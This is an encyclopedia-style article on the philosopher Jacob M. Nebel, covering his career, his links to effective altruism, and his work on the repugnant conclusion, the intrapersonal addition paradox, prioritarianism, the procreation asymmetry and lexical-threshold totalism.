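# Jacob M. Nebel: career and work on population ethics and the aggregation of well-being

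## Career, and the questions Nebel works on

Jacob M. Nebel, who also publishes as Jake Nebel, is an American philosopher at Princeton University. He works in value theory, the study of what makes one thing better than another. Most of his papers are about how to compare one person's well-being with another's, whether it makes sense to add the two together, and how to judge outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

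Nebel is a professor of philosophy at Princeton University, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Princeton's research portal also lists him and his recent papers. Descriptions of him as a philosopher at the University of Southern California (USC) are out of date. They may come partly from PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, which still lists his location as Los Angeles.

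### Education and posts

Nebel earned his first degree, in philosophy, at Princeton, along with a certificate in values and public life. In his last year he shared the Moses Taylor Pyne Honor Prize with Caroline Hanamirian. The prize is Princeton's highest general distinction for an undergraduate, according to Princeton University's *Hanamirian, Nebel named Pyne Prize winners* (2013). The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer had noticed him in the first weeks of a freshman course called "Practical Ethics". As a sophomore, Nebel took one of Singer's graduate seminars. Singer told him to send his final paper to a journal, and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* published it. His senior thesis dealt with cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in human judgement. He also coached high-school debaters, and Harvard's debate tournament named its championship trophy after him.

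Nebel was one of 34 American students to win a Marshall Scholarship for 2013, which pays for up to two years of graduate study in Britain. He planned to take a master's degree in philosophy at Oxford, according to Princeton University's *Princeton senior Nebel awarded Marshall Scholarship*. The totalism he later defended in print came partly from his BPhil thesis there. He took his doctorate at New York University in 2019, and by 2021 he was at USC, the affiliation he gave on a working paper that year. Uppsala University's *Infinite Ethics and the Limits of Impartiality* (2023), a notice for a seminar he gave on 20 October 2023, lists him at Princeton, so he moved back between 2021 and that date.

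### Effective altruism, longtermism and the Global Priorities Institute

Nebel was an early member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how people can do the most good with their money and time. As an undergraduate he co-founded the Princeton chapter of Giving What We Can, a community for effective philanthropy that began in Oxford. The chapter was the second in the United States. In the summer of 2012 he interned at 80,000 Hours, a partner organisation that advises people on careers with a social purpose. In his Marshall application, which Princeton University quotes, he named "improving the world as effectively as possible" as his single cause.

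Much less is on record about what Nebel thinks of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should largely settle what we do now. The evidence consists of a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster. Critics sometimes object that work on such risks, like Pascal's wager on the existence of God, stakes a great deal on a minute probability. One answer is that the disasters are not at all improbable. Nebel accepted this answer but noted that a related worry remains, since a disaster can be quite likely while the chance that any given effort will prevent it is minute. He added that he did not think it reasonable to ignore the tiny reductions in the probability of disaster that we can achieve. Longtermists usually need some such premise, but someone who cares only about people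 alive today could also accept it, since extinction would kill those people too.

Nebel's connection with the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied questions of this kind from 2018 to 2025, is one paper. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2021) was number 10 in the institute's working papers for that year. His co-author H. Orri Stefánsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, gave the institute's Parfit Memorial Lecture on the same material in June 2021. The institute published working papers by outside scholars as well as its own researchers (Global Priorities Institute, *History of GPI*), so a paper in the series does not show that its author held a post there.

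The paper is about how much extra weight to give to people who are badly off. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and most of them want this priority to be moderate. Nebel and Stefánsson show that the moderate position is hard to maintain. Their opening arguments adapt a theorem about risk aversion that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000.

Suppose everyone is at the same level of well-being. A prioritarian thinks, whatever that level is, that it would be worse to take 10 units from half the population in order to give 11 units to the other half. That looks like a mild and sensible dislike of inequality. Now, the prioritarian scores each person's well-being with a function whose slope falls as well-being rises, and the judgement about 10 and 11 constrains the function: a step up of 11 must always add less than a step down of 10 takes away.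 From this it follows that the slope at any level is less than 10/11 of the slope 21 units further down. So if the slope at the starting level is *s*, all the gains anyone could possibly make from there add up to less than

21*s* × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231*s*.

A loss of 231 units counts for at least 231*s*. The prioritarian must therefore refuse to take 231 units from half the population no matter how much the other half would gain, even if the gain were a million times the loss. Few prioritarians want to say that. They can avoid it by giving up the small judgement, but that is the sort of judgement that drew them to the theory.

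Egalitarians object to inequality as such. Nebel and Stefánsson argue that a widely held family of egalitarian views avoids these particular dilemmas but faces stronger ones, and they find every way of avoiding those unpalatable. The dilemmas bear on global priorities when generations replace the halves of a population. The abstract for the lecture, PhilEvents' *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (2021), describes a near-future generation that can accept a slight loss so that a far-future generation gains enormously. Most people would approve of this investment, but prioritarians and egalitarians who do so have to give up some of their aversion to inequality when little is at stake.

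### The basic ideas

All of this concerned a fixed set of people. Most of the work Nebel is known for allows the number of people to vary, and it starts from **totalism**, the view that how good a distribution of well-being is depends only on its total, and that a larger total is always better. Suppose a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Two people at level 50 have a total of 100, and three people at level 40 have a total of 120. Totalism therefore implies that the three are the better population, although each of them is worse off than either of the two.

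Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the subject, showed that totalism entails what he called the **repugnant conclusion**: for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. For example, a million people at level 100 have a total of 100 million, while 101 million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 101 million. Totalism therefore implies that the second population is better. Nebel calls a life barely worth living a mediocre life.

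Dropping totalism is not enough, because Parfit's **mere addition paradox** leads to much the same conclusion without assuming that well-being should be summed. The argument starts with 100 people at level 100 and adds another 100 at level 50, whose lives are well worth living and whose existence harms nobody. It is hard to see how this could make things worse. A population of 200 people at level 80 has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so it seems better than the mixed population. But 200 people at level 80 would then be better than 100 people at level 100. The process can be repeated, with each round doubling the population by adding people at half the starting level, then putting everyone at four-fifths of the starting level. After twenty rounds in all, there are about 105 million people, each at a level a little above 1.

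This reasoning has a gap because it relies on **completeness**, the assumption that of any two things at least one is at least as good as the other. Perhaps neither a career in law nor a career in music is better than the other. If they were equally good, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make law the better career, but many people feel that it would not. Philosophers call such pairs incommensurable. Suppose that the mixed population in the first round is incommensurable with the original one. Then adding people did not make things worse, but the population at level 80 need not be better than the original, even though it is better than the mixed population, so the argument fails in its first round.

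Many proposed solutions to Parfit's puzzle need incommensurable outcomes. Against this, Nebel and his co-authors argue in "The Case for Comparability" (2023) that every comparative expression in natural language, including "better", obeys a form of completeness. One of their arguments, as PhilPeople summarises it, rests on a pattern of inference that looks plainly valid: *x* is F, *y* is not F, so *x* is more F than *y*. If Ann is tall and Bob is not, Ann is taller than Bob. An incommensurable pair with one member F and the other not F would be a counterexample. Erik Carlson and Olle Risberg have replied that the inference is invalid and the argument question-begging, and Nebel and his co-authors have answered them.

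A **prospect** is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. For example, a fair coin toss that gives Ann a life at level 80 on heads and level 20 on tails is a prospect for Ann. In "An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox" (2018), Nebel reconstructs Parfit's puzzle using prospects for one person. According to the **Pareto principle**, what is better for everyone concerned is better overall. For example, a new medicine that cures Ann and Bob and harms nobody makes things better. When the principle is applied to people's prospects instead of to how their lives turn out, it is called *ex ante* Pareto.

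The *ex ante* version seems just as uncontroversial, but it can conflict with other things people believe. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a life at level 4 for certain, or let a coin toss decide which of them gets level 10 and which gets level 0. Both are cautious, and this kind of caution is rational, so the certain 4 is the better prospect for each and therefore, by *ex ante* Pareto, better overall. Yet the coin toss guarantees a higher total, 10 rather than 8. On the Forum, Nebel corrected a writer who had blamed such conflicts on differences in people's attitudes to risk. He pointed out that they can arise even when everyone has the same attitude, as Ann and Bob do, provided that attitude is not neutral, and that totalists are not the only people who face them.

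### A guide to the papers

PhilPeople lists about thirty papers by Nebel from 2018 on. His best known in population ethics are "An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox" and "Totalism without Repugnance" (2022). "Asymmetries in the Value of Existence" (2019) defends the coherence of two claims that seem to conflict: a miserable life is worse for the person who leads it than never existing, yet a happy life is no better for the person who leads it than never existing. Nebel starts from a similar asymmetry about early death and explains it with the idea of conditional goods, things that are good for someone only if some condition holds. "A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction" (2020) argues against the principle that one distribution can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The usual objections to that principle depend on cases in which different people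 exist. Nebel's objection keeps the population fixed but assumes that some levels of welfare are incommensurable, which "The Case for Comparability" rules out.

A second group is about distribution and risk. It includes the paper with Stefánsson and a critique of Lara Buchak, who argues for giving extra weight to the worse off, based on the choices that rational, risk-averse people would make behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. A third, more mathematical group is about whether well-being can be added up at all, and what happens to impartial ethics if the population is infinite. "Conservatisms about the Valuable" (2021), which is somewhat separate from these groups, discusses why it can seem right to keep an old and valuable thing when one could replace it with something just as good.

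Outside value theory, "Normative Reasons as Reasons Why We Ought" (2019) defends the view that a reason to act in some way explains why we ought to act that way. The obvious objection is that we often have reasons to do what we ought not to do. If I have promised to meet a friend and then come upon an injured stranger, the promise is still a reason to go, but I ought to stay. Nebel replies that there can be reasons why we ought to do something even when it is false that we ought to do it. "Hopes, Fears, and Other Grammatical Scarecrows" (2019) discusses a problem for the standard view that verbs such as "believes" and "fears" relate a person to a proposition. If that view is right, it should be possible to replace "that it will rain" with "the proposition that it will rain". But to fear that it will rain is to fear bad weather, not a proposition.

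In "Migration and Social Population Ethics", a forthcoming paper, Nebel and Adam Kern ask how a society should evaluate choices that change the size or make-up of its population through migration. They propose that "mere migration" should count as neutral from the society's point of view. This condition rules out simply summing the well-being of the society's members, because each contented immigrant would raise the total.

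## An argument for the repugnant conclusion from what is good for one person

The mere addition paradox compares whole populations, and most people who resist its conclusion reject one of those comparisons. In *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2019), Nebel reaches the repugnant conclusion without those comparisons. He starts with a single person who may never exist, asks which prospects are best for her, and then moves to populations. He does not want to accept the conclusion but is not comfortable rejecting any of the premises, so he calls the argument a paradox and offers no solution.

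### Sally's prospects

Suppose a couple plans to conceive a child by injecting one sperm into one egg, and only one person, Sally, could come from that sperm and egg. If they go ahead as planned, Sally will certainly have a mediocre life. If they also inject some other material, either Sally will have a wonderful life or fertilisation will fail and she will never exist. The **intrapersonal repugnant conclusion** is the claim that, for Sally and for anyone else, there is a chance of a wonderful life so low that the certain mediocre life is the better prospect for that person. Nebel finds this claim neither obviously true nor obviously false, and he does not find it repugnant.

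His argument for it adds a third option, here called Mixed. The numbers are only illustrative, since the argument does not require numerical measures of well-being.

| Prospect for Sally | One chance in a million | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | never exists |
| Mixed | 101 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 |

Mixed seems better for Sally than Long shot. If the unlikely event happens, she is slightly better off under Mixed. If it doesn't, she has a life worth living, whereas under Long shot she would never have existed. The general premise, the **Probable Addition Principle**, is that one prospect is better for a person than another if it makes her better off in every state of the world in which she would exist under the other, and gives her a life worth living in all the remaining states.

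Safe also seems better than Mixed, because a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life is not worth an almost certain drop from 2 to 1. The premise here is **minimal prudence**. For any very good life, there are two mediocre levels and some probability, however tiny, such that having the higher level for certain is better for a person than a gamble that offers the very good life with at most that probability and the lower level otherwise. In 2019 Nebel thought this premise was beyond serious doubt, but he later defended a lexical-threshold view that conflicts with it. Given that "better for Sally" is transitive, Safe is better for her than Long shot.

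### From one person to a trillion

Four more principles connect Sally's case to populations. Two of them concern egalitarian prospects, in which everyone who exists in a given outcome is equally well off and everyone who might exist has the same chance of existing at each level of well-being.

- The same-number equality claim: two outcomes are equally good if they contain equally many people and all of those people are at the same level.
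- Stochastic indifference for equal risk: two egalitarian prospects are equally good if all their possible outcomes are equally good.
- Weak Pareto for equal risk: an egalitarian prospect is better than another if it is better for each person who might exist in either.
- Certainty equivalence: a guarantee of one outcome is better than a guarantee of another just in case the first outcome is better.

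The argument then compares a million people at level 100 with a lottery over a trillion possible people, divided into a million groups of a million. The lottery picks one group, whose members then exist at level 100, and nobody else ever exists. Whichever group is picked, a million people exist at level 100, so the lottery is exactly as good as the original million for certain. But each of the trillion possible people faces Long shot, and Safe would be better for every one of them. Weak Pareto turns this claim about each person's good into a claim about populations, that guaranteeing all trillion exist at level 2 is better than holding the lottery. Since the lottery is as good as the original million, a trillion people at level 2 are better than a million people at level 100.

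Anyone who thinks a probability of one in a million is too high can choose a lower one. If the right probability is *p*, then *k* wonderful lives are worse than some population of at least *k*/*p* mediocre lives.

Nebel expects more resistance to the Pareto premise than to the other three, so he defends it by induction. If only one person might exist, what is better for her is surely better. Suppose the principle holds for some number of possible people, and one more is added in a way that keeps everyone equal. Her interests agree with everyone else's and there is no inequality to object to, so it is hard to see why her possible existence would make the principle fail. Nebel admits that this argument is not decisive.

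### Familiar escapes

Some answers to Parfit's original puzzle look much worse when applied to a single person. Parfit considered a perfectionist answer, on which losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse even if it brings people a great net benefit. This blocks the step in the original paradox that levels everyone down to mediocrity. Applied to Sally, it implies that her parents should choose Mixed over Safe, however small the chance of a wonderful life. Nebel thinks we could perhaps accept an inegalitarian theory of populations, but not such a reckless theory of choice.

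Critical-level theories say that adding a person makes the world worse if her life, though worth living, falls below some positive level. The parallel claim for Sally would be that a life can be worth living and yet worse for her than never existing, which is hard to make sense of. A neutral life could instead be defined without mentioning nonexistence, as the level that lives approach as they get shorter. But then a person at the critical level would be worse off with a life of almost no length, and no life at all would be better for her than that very short one.

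The more promising reply is that Sally's mediocre life and her nonexistence are not comparable. Noncomparativists hold that one outcome can be better for a person than another only if she exists in both. In the best-known argument for this view, the philosopher John Broome reasons that if existing were better for Sally, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no Sally for it to be worse for.

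Nebel responds by comparing two prospects that depend on the same coin toss. In the first, Sally has a life at level 100 if the coin lands heads and no life if it lands tails. In the second, she has no life if it lands heads and a life at level −100 if it lands tails. The first is clearly better for her. Yet however the coin lands, she would not exist under one of the two prospects, so Broome's reasoning, extended to prospects, implies that the first cannot be better for her. This undermines the argument for noncomparativism, although the view could still be true.

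Noncomparativists can also resist the simplest defence of the Probable Addition Principle, that Mixed is better than Long shot in one state and worse in none. If nonexistence cannot be compared with anything, that kind of reasoning leads to cyclic rankings. The states in the next table are equally likely.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | never exists |
| B | never exists | 10 | 5 |
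| C | 5 | never exists | 10 |

B is better than A in state 2 and no worse in any other state, C is better than B in state 3 and no worse in any other, and A is better than C in state 1 and no worse in any other. But B cannot be better than A overall, C better than B, and A better than C.

But noncomparativists still need a way to rank prospects for a person who might not exist. They might look only at how well off she can expect to be if she does exist. On that view Long shot scores 100 and Mixed barely more than 1, so Mixed is worse and the Probable Addition Principle is false. But the view also ranks a certain life of misery above a small chance of very slightly worse misery, even if she would otherwise never exist. Restricting the view to prospects that are not bad on average avoids this, but Nebel finds a further problem. His example has four equally likely states and two possible people,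 Ann and Bob. In the four states respectively, the first prospect creates Ann alone at level 19, Bob alone at 19, Ann alone at 1 and Bob alone at 1. The second creates Ann alone at 20 in the first state, Bob alone at 20 in the second, and both at 2 in each of the other two. If they exist, Ann and Bob can each expect 10 from the first prospect and 8 from the second, so the view implies that the first is better for both. Yet in every state, whoever exists under the first prospect would have been better off under the second.

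### Reaching the conclusion without probable addition

The Probable Addition Principle is the premise Nebel likes least, though he gives a further argument for it. Tomi Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, finds that argument unconvincing. It assumes that we can ignore any state in which two prospects have the same result, even when the person might not exist. Suppose one prospect gives someone a 1% chance of 101 good years, a minute chance of a slightly bad life, and otherwise no life. A second prospect replaces the slightly bad life with 101 good years, and nonexistence with a single good year. Francis thinks it reasonable to doubt that the second is better, because if the person exists at all, she will almost certainly have an excellent life under the first prospect and a mediocre one under the second.

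That might look like good news for opponents of the repugnant conclusion, but Francis goes on to derive it from a weaker assumption, the **Conditional Value Principle**. A prospect that gives a person some chance of a good life, and otherwise no life, is better for her than one that gives her some chance of a bad life and otherwise no life. He combines this with slightly stronger versions of minimal prudence and stochastic indifference. By a lottery argument like the one above, any population of good lives is then better than any population of bad lives. The rest of his proof moves through a series of prospects, which look like this if we use the earlier numbers:

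| Stage | 99.9% likely | 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a million people at 100 | a million people at 100 |
| 1 | a million at 101 | a million at −1 |
| 2 | a million at 101 | a trillion at 1 |
| 3 | a million at −1 | a trillion at 2 |
| 4 | a trillion at 2 | a trillion at 2 |

In every outcome where only a million people exist, a lottery has picked them from the same trillion possible people. Stage 1 is better than the start for every possible person, because if she exists she will very probably gain a unit of well-being, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a slightly bad life. Stage 2 replaces bad lives with good ones. Stage 3 is also better for everyone, because each person has one chance in a thousand of rising from 1 to 2 and only about one in a million of falling from 101 to −1. Stage 4 again replaces bad lives with good ones, after which a trillion mediocre lives are certain.

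Stages 1 and 3 depend on weak Pareto, which Francis takes to be the only remaining premise that an opponent could seriously reject. He also shows that the principle has strong implications with few other premises, and without transitivity. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely states and 999 groups of ten billion possible people. Under the first plan, a different group exists in each of 999 states, with excellent lives, and all the groups exist in the last state, with mediocre lives. Under the second plan, the group that exists alone in each of the 999 states has mediocre lives, slightly better than those in the first plan, and everyone has an excellent life in the last state. Each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an excellent life and the same chance of a mediocre life under either plan, but the mediocre life is better under the second. So the second plan is better for everyone,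 and by weak Pareto it is better overall, although it is 99.9% certain to produce only mediocre lives.

### Rejecting the Pareto step

Petra Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, accepts the conclusion about Sally but denies that it leads to the repugnant conclusion. She proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose the cut-off is one in a hundred thousand. Each of the trillion possible people has a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life in the lottery. That chance is treated as zero, so the certain mediocre life is better for each of them. But the lottery is certain to give a million people wonderful lives, so there is no small probability to ignore when we judge it as a whole. An option can therefore be worse overall even though it is better for each person.

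This also answers the induction. One more possible person can matter because her chance adds to everyone else's, and the combined chance can pass the cut-off even though no one person's chance does.

Discounting small probabilities requires revising decision theory. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, her Oxford doctoral thesis, acknowledges that discounting violates Independence, the axiom that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect. People who violate Independence are open to money pumps, sequences of choices that leave them with a sure loss, and she calls one of these a difficult challenge for her view. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises the more everyday worry that an agent who gives a possibility probability zero will not take any bet on it. In *Superiority Discounting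 Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Mitchell Barrington replies directly to Kosonen that discounting creates special problems for the people it was meant to help, those who think some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones.

One could also reject weak Pareto and leave decision theory unchanged. Nebel speculates that we value love, creative work and the other things in wonderful lives mainly as impersonal goods, and only secondarily because they are good for somebody. That would explain why we are willing to give up Sally's chance of them for her sake, but not willing to accept a world without any of them. It would also mean treating people as containers for things we care about more than the people themselves, which he finds morally perverse. Francis agrees that opponents of the repugnant conclusion have to believe this. He leans towards keeping weak Pareto and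 accepting the conclusion, partly because rejecting weak Pareto would not answer the older arguments for the conclusion, which compare populations directly.

### Can existence be better or worse for a person?

This leaves open how a life compares with no life at all. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) explores **asymmetric comparativism**, the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life and never existing are incommensurable. He tries to explain how this could be true, but does not claim to prove it.

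The explanation starts with early death. Suppose an asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow. Addie is twenty and Ziggy is a newly conceived zygote, and both will otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think death would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. If both instead face nothing but suffering until eighty, death seems better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it spares him more years of it. On a popular account of the happy case, Ziggy has less of a stake in his future because he has little psychological connection to it. But this weak connection would also give him less of a stake in avoiding future misery, so the account gets the second case wrong.

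Nebel appeals instead to conditional desires. Suppose you want to scratch your nose on the condition that it itches. If it itches and you scratch it, the desire is satisfied. If it itches and you can't scratch it, the desire is frustrated. If it doesn't itch, the desire is cancelled. You should prefer no itch to an itch you can't scratch, but you need not prefer a scratched itch to no itch. Likewise, for conditional goods, frustration is worse than cancellation, but satisfaction need not be better than cancellation.

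Perhaps the most important things in life, such as carrying out our plans or using our reason well, are good for us only once we have plans and the capacity to reason. Death would then frustrate many of Addie's goods but only cancel Ziggy's. If their futures are miserable, Ziggy's death replaces a longer period of frustration with cancellation, so he benefits more from dying than she does. The last step is to suppose that everything good for a person is good only on a condition that requires her to exist. If she never exists, all of it is cancelled. A happy life is then no better for her than nonexistence, while a miserable one is worse. The account depends on what well-being consists of, and Nebel grants that a simple hedonism like Bentham's does not fit it well.

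The view seems to make having children hard to defend. Any child might turn out to be miserable, which would be worse for her than never existing, but a happy life would not be better for her than never existing. Nebel replies that this is the same reasoning that led in a circle above. When some outcomes are incommensurable, a prospect can be worse in one state and better in none without being worse overall.

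Asymmetric comparativism gives its supporters a reason to reject the Probable Addition Principle. Taken literally, the principle implies that a certain life worth living is better for Sally than certain nonexistence, which they deny. They can exempt such cases from the principle, but then they lose the claim that Mixed is better than Long shot in every state, since a life at level 1 is incommensurable with no life. The view helps much less against Francis's principle, which only ranks a chance of a good life above a chance of a bad one. It is also difficult to reconcile with the completeness that Nebel and his co-authors later defended in "The Case for Comparability". If never existing can be better for someone than a miserable life, it is hard to see why it should not be comparable with a happy one.

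### Obligations to create people

More recently, in *The Procreation Asymmetry*, a lecture at Oxford, Nebel (2025) starts from the view that it is wrong to create people with bad lives but not morally required to create people with good ones. He combines this **procreation asymmetry** with the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. Paul Heller, in *2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture*, reports Nebel's explanation of how both can be true: we may have a reason to do something, and even ought to do it, without being morally required to.

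The harder problem is that the asymmetry conflicts with other principles about what is permissible. The lecture's main example has three options, and the numbers are again only illustrative.

| Option | Ann | Each of three Bobs |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | never exists |
| Unequal Big | 60 | 10 |
| Equal Big | 50 | 50 |

It seems wrong to choose Unequal Big when Equal Big is available, since the Bobs would each gain far more than Ann would lose. But if Small were permissible, Unequal Big should be too, because it is better for Ann and the only people it adds have happy lives. So Small is wrong as well. That leaves Equal Big, which is Small plus three happy people, so we are required to create them.

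According to Heller, Nebel's solution is that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. Roughly, you wrong a person if you make her worse off than she would have been under some option that is better overall, unless the only way to make her better off would wrong someone else. Unequal Big wrongs the Bobs, who could have had 50 each. Small leaves Ann worse off than Unequal Big would, but it doesn't wrong her, because helping her would wrong the Bobs. Small doesn't wrong the Bobs either, because they would never exist. Small and Equal Big are therefore both permissible, and the mistake was to infer from the permissibility of Small that Unequal Big is permissible too. The solution relies partly on the goodness of creating happy people, which helps to determine which options are better overall.

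Theories that explain the asymmetry by who could complain also have problems, two of which Elliott Thornley presents in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. One concerns people whose lives are good but could have been better. They can complain about their treatment, as the Bobs can in Unequal Big, but if they had never existed there would have been no complaint.

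Nebel does not extend the demand for victims to what makes one outcome better than another. *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction* (Nebel 2019) argues against the **person-affecting restriction**, on which nothing is better unless it is better for someone. In its main case, the same two people, the twins Cat and Dana, exist whatever happens. Suppose the life of a great philosopher and the life of a great artist are incommensurable, and that asthma makes either life slightly worse, but not worse than the other life. At first Cat is the philosopher and Dana the artist, and both have asthma. If they swapped lives, the outcome would be equally good, since it doesn't matter which twin has which life. Curing both after the swap would be better for each of them, and so better overall. The final outcome is therefore better than the first, but it is not better for Cat, who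 has gone from philosopher with asthma to healthy artist, or for Dana, who has gone from artist with asthma to healthy philosopher.

Defenders of the restriction could deny that there are incommensurable lives, but Nebel thinks there probably are. If so, he thinks the least implausible reply for them is to deny that the swap leaves things equally good. But then it would matter which twin gets which life even when neither is better off than the other, which is odd for a principle that the philosopher Jan Narveson first proposed in a broadly utilitarian spirit.

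## A form of totalism that avoids the repugnant conclusion

Incommensurable lives are a problem for the person-affecting restriction, but Nebel has also used incommensurability to defend totalism against the charge that it entails the repugnant conclusion. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) argues that the entailment depends on treating the value of a life as a single number, an assumption totalists need not make. If each mediocre life adds some fixed positive number to the total, however small, then enough of them will exceed the total for any population of excellent lives. Nebel still adds up the value of lives but does not represent each life's value as a single number.

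### The BPhil thesis

The proposal comes from Nebel's Oxford thesis, *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015), which Parfit supervised. The thesis examines three ways of using incommensurability against the repugnant conclusion. One is critical-band utilitarianism. Its supporters pick a range of well-being levels, say 0 to 5. For each level *c* in the range, they subtract *c* from everyone's well-being and add up the results. One population is at least as good as another if and only if its total is at least as great for every *c*. A new person at level 1 adds 1 to the total if *c* is 0 and subtracts 4 if *c* is 5, so her existence makes things neither better nor worse.

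John Broome objected that this is ad hoc. Options are usually incomparable when different values conflict, as when Sartre's student had to choose between fighting in the Second World War and staying at home with his mother. An extra happy person only adds more of a value that was already present. Nebel agreed with Broome and noted another drawback, which is that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of mediocre lives would not be worse.

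Ralf Bader had proposed, more radically, that populations of different sizes are never comparable. Nebel argued that a version of average utilitarianism avoids the objections to Bader's theory, though he found this version problematic too. He concluded that incommensurability between populations must come from a conflict of values within people's lives, not from a mere difference in numbers.

### Important and trivial goods

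The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and compared it with the life of something like an oyster, which has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and predicted that many people would find this repugnant. Nebel finds it repugnant and wants a solution that works for McTaggart's case as well as Parfit's.

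It is hard to see why pleasure in the second half of the oyster's life should add less value than pleasure in the first, since the oyster does not get bored or remember its past. The corresponding idea for populations, that extra lives add less and less value, is worse because it violates **separability**, the principle that the comparison of two populations does not depend on unaffected people who exist either way. It would make the value of a child born here depend on how many people live on distant planets.

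Nebel instead represents a person's well-being as a pair (*i*, *t*). *i* measures how good her life is in the important ways, which might include knowledge, friendship and virtue. *t* measures how good it is in trivial ways, such as mild pleasures. A mediocre life has *i* = 0 and a positive *t*, while an excellent life must have a positive *i*. Totalists can still add people's well-being one component at a time, so (1, 2) and (3, 5) add up to (4, 7).

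The simplest way to rank the totals is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary. The total with more of the important good is greater, and the trivial good only breaks ties. Any population of excellent lives then ranks above any population of mediocre ones.

The lexical ranking also avoids a negative version of the repugnant conclusion, according to which, for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives just short of being worth living would be worse. This matters because defenders of the original conclusion often claim that we underestimate mediocre lives, and that even affluent Westerners' lives may be barely worth living. If so, a life just short of being worth living is only slightly worse than theirs. It is very hard to believe enough such lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured from birth to death.

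Whether the proposal works depends on what makes life worth living. If the important goods came in arbitrarily small amounts, a vast population with scarcely any of them could still outweigh a smaller, flourishing one. Nebel suggests two ways to prevent this. Perhaps it matters only whether a life is autonomous or meaningful at all, not to what degree. Or perhaps a positive *i* requires a combination of goods, such as close relationships, the appreciation of beauty and some accomplishment, so that anyone who has it is living quite well. Hedonists who think that no pleasure or pain has lexical priority over any other cannot use the proposal.

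### Why the lexical ranking is too extreme

On the lexical ranking, excellent lives are **strongly superior** to mediocre ones, meaning that even one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre lives. Likewise, the smallest gain in the important goods outweighs any loss of the trivial ones. Most people drawn to lexical views want only **weak superiority**, on which some number of excellent lives, perhaps ten billion, is better than any number of mediocre lives.

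But weak superiority implies strong superiority if we also accept separability, transitivity and completeness. Nebel takes the proof from Karsten Klint Jensen. Suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, but that one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre ones.

1. By completeness, a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life.
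2. Add a million mediocre lives to both sides. By separability, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as a million mediocre lives plus one excellent life.
3. Go back to step 1 and add one excellent life to both sides. A million mediocre lives plus one excellent life are at least as good as two excellent lives.
4. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.

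Repeating this shows that ten quadrillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the original supposition.

Nebel will not give up transitivity, and he regards separability as a core feature of totalism, so he rejects completeness. Step 1 then fails, because one excellent life and a million mediocre lives may be incommensurable.

A similar proof does not need completeness. If a million mediocre lives were better than one excellent life, two million would be better than two, and so on for any number of excellent lives. Anyone who accepts separability and transitivity but rejects the repugnant conclusion must therefore hold that no number of mediocre lives is better than even one excellent life. Nebel calls this strong noninferiority.

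Nebel finds it much easier to accept than strong superiority, because it leaves us a choice. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure many mild headaches. He thinks we may do either if there are enough headaches. But if we could spare her a year of torture, it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead, however many there were.

### The lexical-threshold view

To get these results, Nebel sets two thresholds. A difference in the important good greater than Δ outweighs any difference in the trivial good. The other threshold, δ, is the largest amount of trivial good that an amount Δ of the important good outweighs. According to the **lexical-threshold view**, a quantity of well-being (*i*<sub>X</sub>, *t*<sub>X</sub>) is at least as great as (*i*<sub>Y</sub>, *t*<sub>Y</sub>) if and only if either

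1. *i*<sub>X</sub> − *i*<sub>Y</sub> > Δ; or
2. *i*<sub>X</sub> ≥ *i*<sub>Y</sub>, and either
   - (a) *t*<sub>X</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>Y</sub>, or
   - (b) (*i*<sub>X</sub> − *i*<sub>Y</sub>) / (*t*<sub>Y</sub> − *t*<sub>X</sub>) > Δ/δ.

Clause (b) applies when one population has modestly more of the important good than another but less of the trivial good. It sets a rate of exchange between the two goods. Suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000, so the rate is 0.01. Let an excellent life be (1, 0) and a mediocre life be (0, 1).

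| Excellent lives | Mediocre lives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | The excellent life is better, since 1/99 is more than 0.01 |
| 1 | 200 | Incommensurable, since 1/200 is less than 0.01 |
| 5 | 400 | The excellent lives are better, since 5/400 is more than 0.01 |
| 5 | 600 | Incommensurable, since 5/600 is less than 0.01 |
| 11 | any number | The excellent lives are better, since 11 is more than 10 |

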